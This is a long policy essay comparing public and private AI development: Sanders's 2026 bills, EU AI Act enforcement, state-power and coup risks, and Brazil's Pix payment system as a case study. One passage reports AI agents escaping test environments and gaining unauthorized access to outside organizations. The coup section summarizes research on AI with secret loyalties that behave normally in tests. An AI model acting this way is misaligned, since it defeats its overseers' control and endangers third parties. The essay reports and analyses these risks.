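To end the race completely, governments would have to put frontier development into one project and stop everyone else from training rival models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) goes partway toward this by proposing a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies alongside three other institutions: national regulation with risk assessments and approvals, an international agency to monitor it, and an AI equivalent of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. All four would depend on controlling computing power, which is easier to track than ideas because frontier training needs so many specialized chips.

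An American-led project would probably exclude China. The race would then have fewer competitors, but they might be more hostile to each other.

A single project would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled it would control the most capable AI, and people who objected to its conduct would have no comparable developer to turn to. Tan and colleagues, who cite the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among others, prefer a consortium partly because it can reach the necessary scale without putting one nation or organization in charge. They consider a consortium better for both safety and economic efficiency.

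The racing model, in which fewer teams usually means less danger, seems to contradict that because it covers only accidents. An AI that works as intended counts as a success in the model, whoever owns it and whatever they do with it. Merging all the developers could therefore make an accident less likely and deliberate misuse more likely. Shared control by several governments would reduce the danger of misuse but slow decisions, and it would not reassure people who distrust state power in general.

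### Half the stock

The main American proposals of 2026 would leave AI development to private companies but give the public a stake in them or a veto over them. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. According to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The stock would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion, which would distribute 5 percent of its value each year, enough to pay every American more than $1,000.

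It is hard to see where this money would initially come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its stock, so it would have to rely on dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies are not profitable. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and because the holders of the other half of the shares would receive the same amount, companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends.

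A public stake nevertheless found unlikely supporters. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked to meet Sanders and told him that he too wanted the public to own equity in AI companies, though not 50 percent. Trump, whose administration had already acquired a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, spoke of a partnership with the American public. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for such a partnership existed at that point.

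Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that Sanders's bill would handicap American companies and drive them offshore. The bill has rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax, but they could not stop founders from starting new companies abroad. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes in general overlook the "civic dividends".

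### Why shares might not bring control over safety

Altman and Trump mostly discussed sharing the profits. Sanders also wants the public to be able to "say no" to harmful developments, which requires more than a share of the income. The government's stake in Intel, for example, came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

An independent commission would use the voting shares in Sanders's fund to block harmful decisions. But shareholders vote mainly on directors and major transactions. Managers decide how long to test a model and when to release it, and they know far more about the model than shareholders. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but would need an ally to pass one. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also wanted the government to have equal representation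 on company boards. Board seats would bring the government closer to managers' decisions, but the bill's summary mentions only voting shares.

The commission would also have mixed motives. Its mandate would cover worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Only one of its seven seats would go to an AI safety expert. If the commission delayed a profitable model, the fund might lose value and every American's payment might shrink.

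Supporters of the fund have a better safety argument that they could make more of. An owner of half of every major AI company gains little when one of them beats another and loses a great deal in a disaster. If managers gave that owner's interests the same weight as those of their other shareholders, enmity in the two-developer example would fall from 1 to 0.5, and full safety would become the best choice for both. But companies with the same owner also have less reason to undercut each other on price, so the fund might improve safety while weakening competition. It also would not affect foreign developers.

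### A Department of AI

A government can also forbid a dangerous model without owning a stake in its developer. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a cabinet-level department with that power. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call, companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and obtain approval before releasing it. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties that include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty".

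Such rules would address the race more directly than a public model could, because they would end the reward for haste for all American developers at once. They could also replace voluntary promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complained that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all pledged to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but had done little to follow through.

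The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and its weak point is how it defines the term. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first part might cover models that are already on sale. Sanders's two bills also fit together badly because, if both passed, the government would own half of the companies whose products its new department had to approve.

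Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the ban, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares many of Sanders's worries, wanted a more measured approach. Opponents of a pause also argue that China would keep developing AI regardless. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which Sanders compared to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. However, the American pause would begin before any such agreement existed.

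## The case against state-built models

Critics of public AI models make two arguments. The first is that a public model is a poor tool, and governments would do better to use regulation, antitrust law and their own buying power. The second is that a public model is dangerous, because a state can compel, watch and punish people in ways that no company can. Many critics make both arguments, although the regulation favored in the first only works if people can trust the state with some power over AI.

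### Cheap alternatives already exist

The regulation-first case begins with cheap open-weight models, which already help to hold down prices and give buyers an alternative, as advocates want a public model to do. Menlo's figures suggest that in a single year a token from an open model went from about half the price of one from a closed model to less than a fifth, assuming Menlo's usage and spending shares cover the same companies. A government that spent three years building a competitor might find that market prices had long since fallen below the price it had planned to beat.

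Part of that change may come from closed models getting more expensive, or from customers choosing more expensive ones. Businesses still spend 96 percent of their model spending on closed models. But this is also a problem for advocates of a public model, because buyers who won't switch to the best open models are unlikely to switch to a public one that is no better.

A more serious reply is that access to a private model can disappear overnight. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. A German company that had built its software around Fable 5 would have had to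 find another model that evening. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

But the state cut off access, and Washington could have switched off an American public model at least as easily. The episode gives other countries a reason to want a model they control, but they could get much of that protection by keeping a copy of a good open-weight model on their own computers, where no foreign government can disable it. The reply therefore supports public hosting more than public training.

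### Crowding out

Another argument is that a subsidized public model would drive out private ones. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group that favors markets, has made the fullest version of this argument about other digital services. ICLE's *The Governance of Digital Public Infrastructure* compares payment and identity systems in several countries and concludes that governments should mostly set rules and let private firms build the systems.

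Critics argue that a public operator can charge nothing because taxpayers or the firms it regulates cover the cost. If it is also the regulator, it can require everyone to connect to its system and keep rivals waiting for permission. In their view, private firms then can't earn back what they invest, so they invest less. Once those firms have gone, the public operator has little reason to improve, and the country is stuck with aging technology.

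ICLE's main examples are two payment systems, Brazil's Pix and India's UPI. A week after WhatsApp announced a new payment service in Brazil, the central bank issued a rule, which it used to suspend the service in June 2020. The bank launched Pix about five months later. India banned merchant fees on UPI. According to ICLE, this hurt banks and small payment companies and favored Google and Walmart, which could make money from their users in other ways.

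But ICLE thinks FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, has treated private rivals fairly. The law requires FedNow to recover its costs over the long run, and it charges banks 4.5 cents per transfer, the same as the private network that large American banks own. ICLE recommends this kind of pricing for public systems generally, and it recommends separating the people who run a system from those who regulate the market.

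A public AI model could follow both rules. It would have to charge enough to cover training and running costs, so it would probably lower prices less than a free model would. But it could still undercut a private company that charged far more than its costs.

Full cost recovery also makes waste more visible. FedNow cost $540 million to develop and costs $245 million a year to run. ICLE thinks a private contractor would probably have needed less, though it offers no direct comparison. Brazil's central bank gives figures of $4 million and $8 million for Pix, which ICLE finds surprisingly low.

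The harm from crowding out depends on what the private companies would have done next. In the earlier pricing example, a free public model of quality 0.8 cut a private company's revenue from 0.25 to 0.05. If training costs the company 0.10, it shuts down and everyone uses the public model. Users then gain 0.40 in total, before taxes, compared with 0.125 when the private company had the market to itself, so they are better off at first.

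More generally, a free model of quality s gives users a total gain of s / 2. A private monopoly with a model of quality q charges q / 2, sells to half of them and leaves them with a gain of q / 8. Users therefore lose from crowding out only if

q / 8 > s / 2, which means q > 4s.

The private model would have to become more than four times as good as the public one. But if the company's profits also count as a benefit, its model produces 3q / 8 in total and only needs to be a third better, leaving aside what either model costs to train. Quality has no natural unit, so these ratios are not predictions. They do show that crowding out is mainly a worry about the future, when a public model may have driven out companies that would soon have built much better ones. The real market also has several private companies, and competition among them benefits users more than a monopoly would, so losing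 all of them would do more harm than the example suggests.

One precedent for a public option is CoDi, a payment system that Mexico's central bank launched in 2019. ICLE reports that it reached only about 8 percent adoption in its first year and a half, and that private digital wallets are popular in Mexico. ICLE also compares centralized state systems to the Trabant, the East German car that hardly changed between 1964 and 1990. That comparison is weaker because East Germany generally prohibited private competition, while a public option leaves private suppliers free to compete.

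Critics often predict both that a public model will be too poor to use and that it will put its private rivals out of business. One model is unlikely to do both unless the government forces people to use it, because a model that nobody wants would waste money without taking customers from its rivals.

### Law that binds every developer

The best argument for regulation over a public model is that a law applies to all developers. Even if a public model is very safe, OpenAI and Google don't have to copy it.

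The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers over their developers took effect on August 2, 2026, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that they cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The powers belong to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises them through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three, in rising order of severity:

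1. The office can demand documents, such as summaries of training data and reports on a model's abilities (Article 91 of the Act).
2. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of scientific experts raises an alarm, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access to the model, including source code (Article 92).
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93).

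The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. Such fines may be rare. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the "first tool of choice" is a technical discussion with the company, with formal powers in reserve. A company can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

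The Act had its first real test within months. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Although a public model could have shown the two companies a better way to contain an agent, it would not have given regulators the power to make them explain what went wrong.

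Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the models broke out during testing. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the Act does little to regulate some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. That would be a reason to amend the Act rather than to build a public model, which would not fill the gap.

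Enforcement also takes people, and Christoph describes the AI Office as significantly underresourced, citing a recommendation that its staff for supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. Most of the people who could do this work are in the private sector. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into private-sector jobs, and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power.

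She also points out that the American government's testing center relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies. In May, the Trump administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan how the government would vet new models, which would give the companies a say in how their own models are inspected. A regulator that depends on companies in this way may end up believing whatever they say.

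Vincent and colleagues' claim that building models makes a public body a better regulator is strongest here. But Hatheway's own remedy is a network of independent research institutes with enough money and computing power to test private models and publish the results. That would cost far less than training a frontier model and produce much of the same expertise. If the regulator's main problem is ignorance, public testing is probably the better thing to fund first.

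### Competition rules and government contracts

Competition rules can also open a market without a public supplier. ICLE cites an EU directive that required banks to open their systems to outside payment apps. Private firms built the apps, and the regulator had no app of its own to favor. A similar rule for AI might require cloud companies to host rival models on equal terms, much as Sitaraman and Pascal propose. It would do less for people who can't afford any of the available models.

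Government procurement is quicker because it needs no new law. An agency can refuse to buy a model that has not passed an outside safety test, and if the contract is large enough, the company may also test the version it sells to everyone else.

A large buyer can also push for weaker safeguards. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to use Anthropic's Claude on classified networks under restrictions that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Early in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. Procurement improves safety only when the officials in charge want it to, and the same is true of a public model.

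### The state as the more dangerous owner

The Pentagon dispute also illustrates the state-power argument against state-built models. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate organization with its own rules. If the Pentagon had built the model itself, individual employees might have objected, but there would have been no outside supplier to refuse.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made this case in a social media post on June 5, 2026, attacking Sanders's bill for half-ownership of AI companies. He argued that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should worry even more about a central government AI, which he called "a system with even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior" (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). In the same post, he warned that America could beat China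 in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system, in which the state rewards and punishes citizens for their conduct (Fortune, 2026).

Sacks was writing about government ownership of the leading companies, but parts of his worry also apply to a public chatbot competing with them. The chatbot could hold a record of what people had asked it about their health, debts and politics, and the body holding that record might belong to the same state as the police and the tax office. A company can close the account of a customer it dislikes, but a state can also stop that person's benefits or prosecute them. It can also compel people to use its system, for instance by making the public model the only way to apply for a pension.

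The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* that a government that shares in the profits will inevitably come to share in the decisions, especially if it is also the industry's regulator, customer and military partner. CEI worries more about an AI "aligned with political power" than about one whose aims conflict with humanity's. "Inevitably" is too strong, given that the government took its stake in Intel without a board seat. But officials would directly control a publicly built model from the start.

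### How AI could help a leader seize power

Research on coups makes the most alarming version of this argument. It starts from the fact that rulers need help. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, identifies three ways in which AI could remove this check:

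- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally in tests and reveal their real allegiance later.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, hacking or planning a takeover.

In one of the report's scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis, before anyone has planned a coup. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a dictator with obedient AI would no longer need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings.

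All this requires AI far more capable than the models available when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and most of it also requires armies and governments to rely on that AI. A university model that helps people fill in forms does little to bring about either condition. The argument is strongest against a single state-led frontier project, and Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

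The case against state-built models doesn't show that private owners are safer. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest source of danger from secret loyalties, because a chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient AI could order it to build such loyalties into the next generation of models without anyone else knowing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased system and gradually use it to gather power for themselves.

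Forethought advises spreading access among several independent groups and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. By this logic, a competent public model might make the world slightly safer by adding another supplier, but it would make the world less safe if it replaced the private ones.

### Private ownership is a weak barrier

The state-power case also assumes that private ownership keeps the state out, which recent American experience suggests is only partly true. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's request, but when the government issued an order in June, the company switched off two models the same day. The government has also been buying into private companies. Fortune cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20.

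The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that AI companies have invited government attention. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because it could help hackers, it in effect accepted that some AI is too dangerous to sell like an ordinary product. After that concession, it is hard to explain why a handful of executives should decide who gets access. The industry's concentration also makes state control easier, since a government has to pressure only three or four companies.

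With the right legal order, a government can usually demand users' data from a private company too. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to detect attempts to get around its safeguards. But a company can challenge the order in court, while an agency that already holds the data needs no order. Private ownership therefore makes abuse by a government harder, though how much harder depends mostly on the courts.

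An open model avoids some of the problem of state power, whoever builds it. If people run it on their own computers or choose among independent hosts, no single organization sees all their questions. The objection is therefore much weaker when a public body trains and publishes a model than when it operates a national chatbot. This distinction is of limited help to advocates of public models, because most people would need the hosted chatbot.

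### Where the two cases conflict

The regulation-first case requires giving officials the power to demand source code, inspect unreleased models and pull products from the market, which would alarm anyone who fears the state. The June order was an act of regulation, and by Anthropic's account the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believes officials were reacting to a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing it this way, but the shutdown was clearly fast.

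ICLE's account of Brazil has a similar problem. Pix gave the central bank a motive for keeping WhatsApp out, but the bank's authority to do so came from its role as regulator. Moving Pix to a separate operator would reduce that motive without removing the authority.

The European Commission already has this authority over AI companies, and it may soon have a motive to favor one of them. Its president wants a European AI Research Council, and the EU plans to fund huge computing centers. If these eventually produced a rival to ChatGPT, the Commission would be funding one competitor while enforcing the AI Act against the others. ICLE's advice to separate the operator from the regulator would then apply to the EU as much as to Brazil.

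A person can consistently hold both views by trusting regulators who must follow a public procedure and answer to courts, while trusting no government to run a model. Anthropic's position is close to this. The company says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. The EU's sequence of requests, evaluations and corrective measures looks more like such a process than the June order did. A determined government might still ignore the process, as it might ignore any law. But rejecting regulation for that reason would leave the companies without any outside control, which Forethought's research suggests would also be dangerous.

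### The questions that divide the positions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much efficiency to give up for protection against a bad government. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact:

1. Does a public system lower prices and weaken dominant private firms, or does it mainly drive out the smaller ones?
2. When private companies build on a public system, does concentration return among them?
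3. Do public operators prevent breaches and fraud better than private ones?
4. How often do states misuse the systems they run, or lose control of them to insiders, political factions or companies?
5. Can public bodies build AI models good enough for people to choose, and keep them up to date?
6. Do private developers change their safety practices because of what a public model does, or only when a law or a large customer requires it?
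7. How much can payment and identity systems, which do a fixed job and change slowly, reveal about AI?

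## Whether a public system weakens private market power: Pix in Brazil

Pix in Brazil is a test of whether a public system weakens dominant companies or mainly drives out small ones. Pix competes with card companies for shoppers' payments. It also changed how banks compete, because every Pix payment runs between accounts at banks or payment companies. The evidence on banks is fairly good, but there is much less on card companies, which are closer to the private rivals a public AI model would face.

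### How a Pix payment works

To pay in a shop, a customer opens her bank's app and scans the shop's QR code. To pay a friend, she can enter a "key" such as the friend's phone number, and Pix looks up the linked account. Her bank sends the payment through the central bank's settlement system, which moves the money to the other bank, and the recipient has it within seconds. The payment fails if either bank takes longer than 40 seconds to process it.

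Brazil's central bank runs Pix's settlement system and writes the rules. Banks and payment companies hold the accounts, build the apps and deal with customers. *The Effect of Instant Payments on the Banking System* (Gonzalez, Ma and Zeng, 2024) attributes much of Pix's success to its ease of use and to the central bank's requirement that all banking customers have access through apps with common standards.

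Banks with more than 500,000 depositors had to join Pix. Sarkisyan (2023) counts 38 of them in one part of *Instant Payment Systems and Competition for Deposits* and 36 in another. Smaller banks could stay out, but joining was cheap. Banks paid 0.01 reais, a fraction of a US cent, for every ten transfers. More than 95 percent of banks joined within two months, and the number of participants reached about 790.

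Pix now has 154 million users, and in 2025 it carried 80 billion payments worth more than 35 trillion reais (Cecchin, 2026, *Pix faz 6 anos com 154 milhões de usuários*). On November 6, 2026, it handled a record 319.7 million payments, according to central bank figures in Máximo's *Pix bate recorde e supera 319 milhões de transações em um dia* (2026). Among adults on the government's register of low-income households, 72 percent made at least one Pix payment in 2023, according to a presentation by Galípolo (2026), the central bank's president.

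### How small banks gained deposits

Before Pix, Brazil's biggest banks were much more convenient than the others. Sarkisyan defines a large bank as one with more than 50 million depositors. The average large bank had 2,064 regional offices, and the average small bank had 52. All the large banks offered the salary accounts that many employers require, but only about 5 percent of small banks did. Large banks could therefore pay savers less interest. Pix removed part of this advantage, because workers whose wages arrived at a large bank could now move them to a small one within seconds for free.

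To measure the effect, Sarkisyan combined monthly Pix data for Brazil's 5,570 municipalities with branch accounts from 313 banks. Simply comparing places with more and less Pix use would be misleading, because people used Pix more where banks already competed more, and because the pandemic was changing how people spent and saved.

Sarkisyan's solution was to compare municipalities that had eased their COVID restrictions by September 2020 with those that had not. People in the reopened municipalities were spending more, so they used Pix more when it launched in November. Any direct effect of reopening on bank deposits should have appeared by October, before Pix existed. Sarkisyan therefore attributes the differences that appeared from November onward to Pix.

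The main result concerns a municipality with five banks of equal size. If Pix payments there rise by 1,000 reais per person (about $200), the market becomes as competitive within five months as if it had six equal banks. On a scale where a monopoly scores 1, the Herfindahl index with five banks is

5 × (1/5)² = 0.20,

and with six it is

6 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.167.

This is a fall from 2,000 to 1,667 on the 10,000-point scale, which would take the market below the American threshold for high concentration.

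This is a large effect for a few months, but the example is not typical. The average municipality in the study had an index of 0.63, as one would expect in a town with one or two banks, and Pix payments averaged about 620 reais per person a month. A newer version of the study, *Instant Payment Systems and Competition for Deposits* (Sarkisyan, 2025), also reports a weaker effect in concentrated markets, where banks had more market power. In areas where many people had no bank account, large banks gained more deposits, perhaps because they were the only ones nearby.

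The number of small-bank branches did not increase with Pix use. Deposits moved toward existing small banks, so Pix helped them compete but did not attract many new ones, at least at first. This is evidence against the fear that a public system mainly hurts small firms. But these banks distributed Pix rather than competing with it, and a small company with its own payment system might have fared very differently.

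### Whether savers got a better deal

Customers don't necessarily benefit when market shares become more equal. In the earlier pricing example, a public model lowered the private price but left the private company with the same share of users. Brazil's deposit market looks more like the reverse, because market shares changed but savers did not clearly get better interest rates.

After Pix use doubled, small banks' deposit rates fell by 0.14 percentage points relative to those of large banks. Sarkisyan attributes this to small banks becoming more convenient, so that they no longer needed to pay as much to attract savers. That makes sense, since they would have had to raise their rates if they were buying the extra deposits. Small banks still paid more than large ones. The study finds no sign that large banks raised their rates in response, as the estimate for them is negative and too imprecise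 to distinguish from zero.

Brazilian banks' overall interest margin, roughly the gap between what they earn on loans and what they pay for funds, had also been stable. Small banks became more profitable relative to large ones. Sarkisyan's evidence therefore shows more clearly that market power moved from large banks to small ones than that it shrank.

Later research is more encouraging. Liang, Sampaio and Sarkisyan (2024), in *Digital Payments and Monetary Policy Transmission*, find that Pix reduced banks' market power and made them respond more to changes in the central bank's interest rate. *Digital Payments and Monetary Policy* (2026) studies the later introduction of Pix Saque, which lets people withdraw cash using Pix. Pix Saque increased Pix use most in areas with many registered sole traders. Deposit spreads, the interest that savers give up by keeping money in a bank, narrowed as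 Pix use rose. This finding is closer to what savers would want from competition, and it doesn't depend on COVID restrictions.

Savers also benefit from convenience, which interest rates don't capture. Using a model of how people choose banks, Sarkisyan estimated that the average Brazilian was better off with Pix than without it by the equivalent of $380 in deposits per quarter. This number is hard to take literally. Average output in the study is 32,000 reais per person a year, or about $1,500 a quarter, so if the benefit were income, it would equal a quarter of that output. It is probably safer to conclude that depositors gained than to rely on the amount. Sarkisyan also says that weighing the advantages and disadvantages requires a fuller model of the economy.

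### How far to trust the deposit results

The study's biggest weakness is its short time span. Its main estimates for deposits compare only October and November 2020, and it tracks concentration for only five months after the launch. Sarkisyan reports similar results for up to eight months. Large banks could have responded later with better apps or higher interest rates.

The estimated size of the effect also depends on the method. The table shows how much small banks' deposits and interest rates changed relative to those of large banks when Pix use roughly doubled.

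| Method | Checking deposits | Savings deposits | Time deposits | Deposit interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +3.0% | +3.2% | +4.3% | −14 basis points |
| COVID method, 2023 version | +3.3% | No clear effect | +15.0% | – |
| COVID method, 2025 version | +1.9% | No clear effect | +17.4% | – |
| COVID method, six months around the launch, 2025 version | +1.1% | +1.7% | +0.9% | −18 basis points |

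The direction of Pix's effect on deposits is much better established than its size. Small banks gain checking deposits in every row, but the effect on time deposits, which lock up money for a fixed period, ranges from about 1 percent to 17 percent. The last row uses a longer window and a more standard statistical technique, so the extra months may not explain the whole difference.

The method also assumes that reopening had no delayed effect on where people kept their money. If reopened businesses took two months to change banks, for example, the estimated effect of Pix would wrongly include those changes. Several checks make this less likely. Sarkisyan gets similar results by comparing places with and without fast mobile internet, which makes Pix easier to use. Tests on other years suggest that seasonal patterns are not responsible. These checks all compare municipalities with one another,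 so they cannot show what happened to Brazil as a whole.

### Riskier lending

Faster payments may also have made some banks riskier. Suppose Bank A's customers send 100 million reais to Bank B's customers during a day and receive 90 million back. Under the old system, the banks could wait until evening and settle only the 10 million difference. With Pix, every payment has to go through immediately, so if most of the outgoing payments come in the morning, Bank A needs far more than 10 million reais on hand.

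*The Effect of Instant Payments on the Banking System* (Ding, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the Gonzalez paper, examines how banks responded to Pix between November 2020 and March 2023. It relies on payments that failed because other banks' computers were too slow. These failures make Pix less useful to a bank's customers, who then use it less for reasons the bank can't control. An increase of one standard deviation in a bank's Pix use raised the share of its assets in cash and government bonds by 15.4 percentage points. In its loan portfolio, the share of prime loans fell by 21.8 points and the share of riskier subprime loans rose by 18.6 points.

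According to the researchers, a bank with a bigger cushion of safe assets has less to lose when loans go bad, so it takes more risks with the rest of its money. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Instant Payments Expose Banks to New Risks* reports that the extra risk was concentrated in banks with little capital of their own. Among the banks that used Pix the most, subprime loans rose from about 22 percent of loans in 2020 to 35 percent by mid-2022, although the pandemic could explain some of the increase.

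The true effects may be much smaller. *The Effect of Instant Payments on Banks*, a presentation of the same research by Ding, Gonzalez and colleagues, includes ordinary regressions on 64 institutions. These show liquid assets rising by only 2.2 points and subprime loans by 5.4, with no effect on defaults. Either the ordinary regressions miss most of the effect or the failed-payment method exaggerates it. Dal Borgo, an economist at Mexico's central bank, gives a reason to suspect the failed-payment method in a critique, *The Effect of Instant Payments on the Banking System* (2025). The method weights each failure by how much business the two banks do together. That amount changes with customers' behavior, so the weights are not really outside a bank's control. Dal Borgo suggests fixing them at their levels before Pix.

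Some of the riskier loans may also have gone to people who had never been able to borrow, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge could be good for financial inclusion in the long run. The danger comes from the speed of payments, not from public ownership. Yao Zeng, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that stablecoins, private digital tokens tied to a currency, could put similar pressure on banks.

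### Whether card companies lost ground

Pix is much cheaper for shops than cards are. Sarkisyan cites estimated merchant fees of 0.22 percent for Pix, 1 percent for debit cards and 2.2 percent for credit cards. Brazilian shops can legally charge more for card payments, so customers may notice the difference too.

If the public system were crushing its private rivals, card use should be falling, but it isn't. Central bank figures in Monitor do Mercado's *Pagamentos crescem 14% e somam R$ 68,2 trilhões no Brasil* compare the second half of 2025 with the same period of 2024:

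| Payment method | Payments, second half of 2025 | Share of all payments | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix | 42.9 billion | 54.7% | 24.3% |
| All cards | 23.8 billion | 30.4% | – |
| Credit cards | – | – | 9.4% |
| Prepaid cards | – | – | 2.2% |
| Debit cards | – | – | None |

Credit cards were still growing quickly five years after Pix arrived. But payments of all kinds grew by 12.9 percent, and these figures imply that Pix accounted for more than nine-tenths of the increase. All other payments combined grew by less than 2 percent. Card companies have therefore lost market share without losing business, though they might have grown faster without Pix.

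Part of the reason is that Pix first replaced payment methods other than credit cards. Sarkisyan finds that it mainly replaced cash. McKinsey's *How instant payments are transforming the financial landscape* reports that among electronic methods it first disrupted debit cards and boletos, the payment slips that many Brazilians used for bills. Unlike ordinary Pix payments, credit cards also let customers borrow until the bill is due. This may be changing, since banks now let customers pay in installments through Pix. Dourado (2026), in *Pix faz 6 anos e já responde por mais da metade*, reports that credit and recurring payments are among the system's next targets.

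The more important question is whether Pix forced card companies to lower their fees. Sarkisyan's figures don't show this, because they compare the costs of different payment methods, not the cost of cards before and after Pix. The 2025 version of the study still gives a credit card fee of 2.2 percent, but this may be the old estimate repeated. A convincing test would compare card fees in industries where customers took up Pix quickly with fees in industries where they did not.

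Shops can save money even if card fees stay the same. McKinsey's survey of small and medium-sized businesses found that Pix made up about 40 percent of their sales. If all of those sales had previously been on credit cards, a shop's average fee would have fallen from 2.2 percent to

0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 0.22 ≈ 1.4 percent.

If the payments had been in cash, the shop would now pay a small fee instead of none, but it would also have less cash to count and guard. The savings therefore depend on which payment methods Pix replaced, and much of what it replaced was cash.

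American officials evidently believe that Pix hurts card companies. The polling company Ipsos (2026) notes that this was one reason given for a proposed US tariff on some Brazilian goods. The payment figures suggest that any harm so far has come more from slower growth than from losing customers.

### Compulsory and voluntary systems

Sarkisyan's comparison of Pix with two older payment systems suggests that a system's effect on competition depends heavily on which banks can join. The boleto, which a group of large Brazilian banks had used since 1993, was available at only about 15 percent of banks. Its introduction made deposit markets more concentrated overall, even though small banks gained time deposits. Swish, a Swedish payment app created by six large banks, also increased concentration slightly. If only large banks can offer a convenient new service, customers have another reason to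 choose a large bank.

This is an argument for open access more than for public ownership. A private system that every bank could join cheaply might have had much the same effect as Pix. But large banks have little reason to create one, because it would give away part of their advantage, and they have a reason to stay out of one that somebody else creates.

A payment needs both sides to be connected, so if a system covers half of all accounts, only about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs of people can pay each other. At 90 percent coverage, about 81 percent of pairs can. Brazil required the few dozen banks whose absence would have limited Pix the most to join, and about 750 other institutions then joined voluntarily.

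The US Federal Reserve launched FedNow in July 2023, and banks can choose whether to join. FedNow competes with The Clearing House's RTP network, a private, bank-owned system that charges the same 4.5 cents per transfer.

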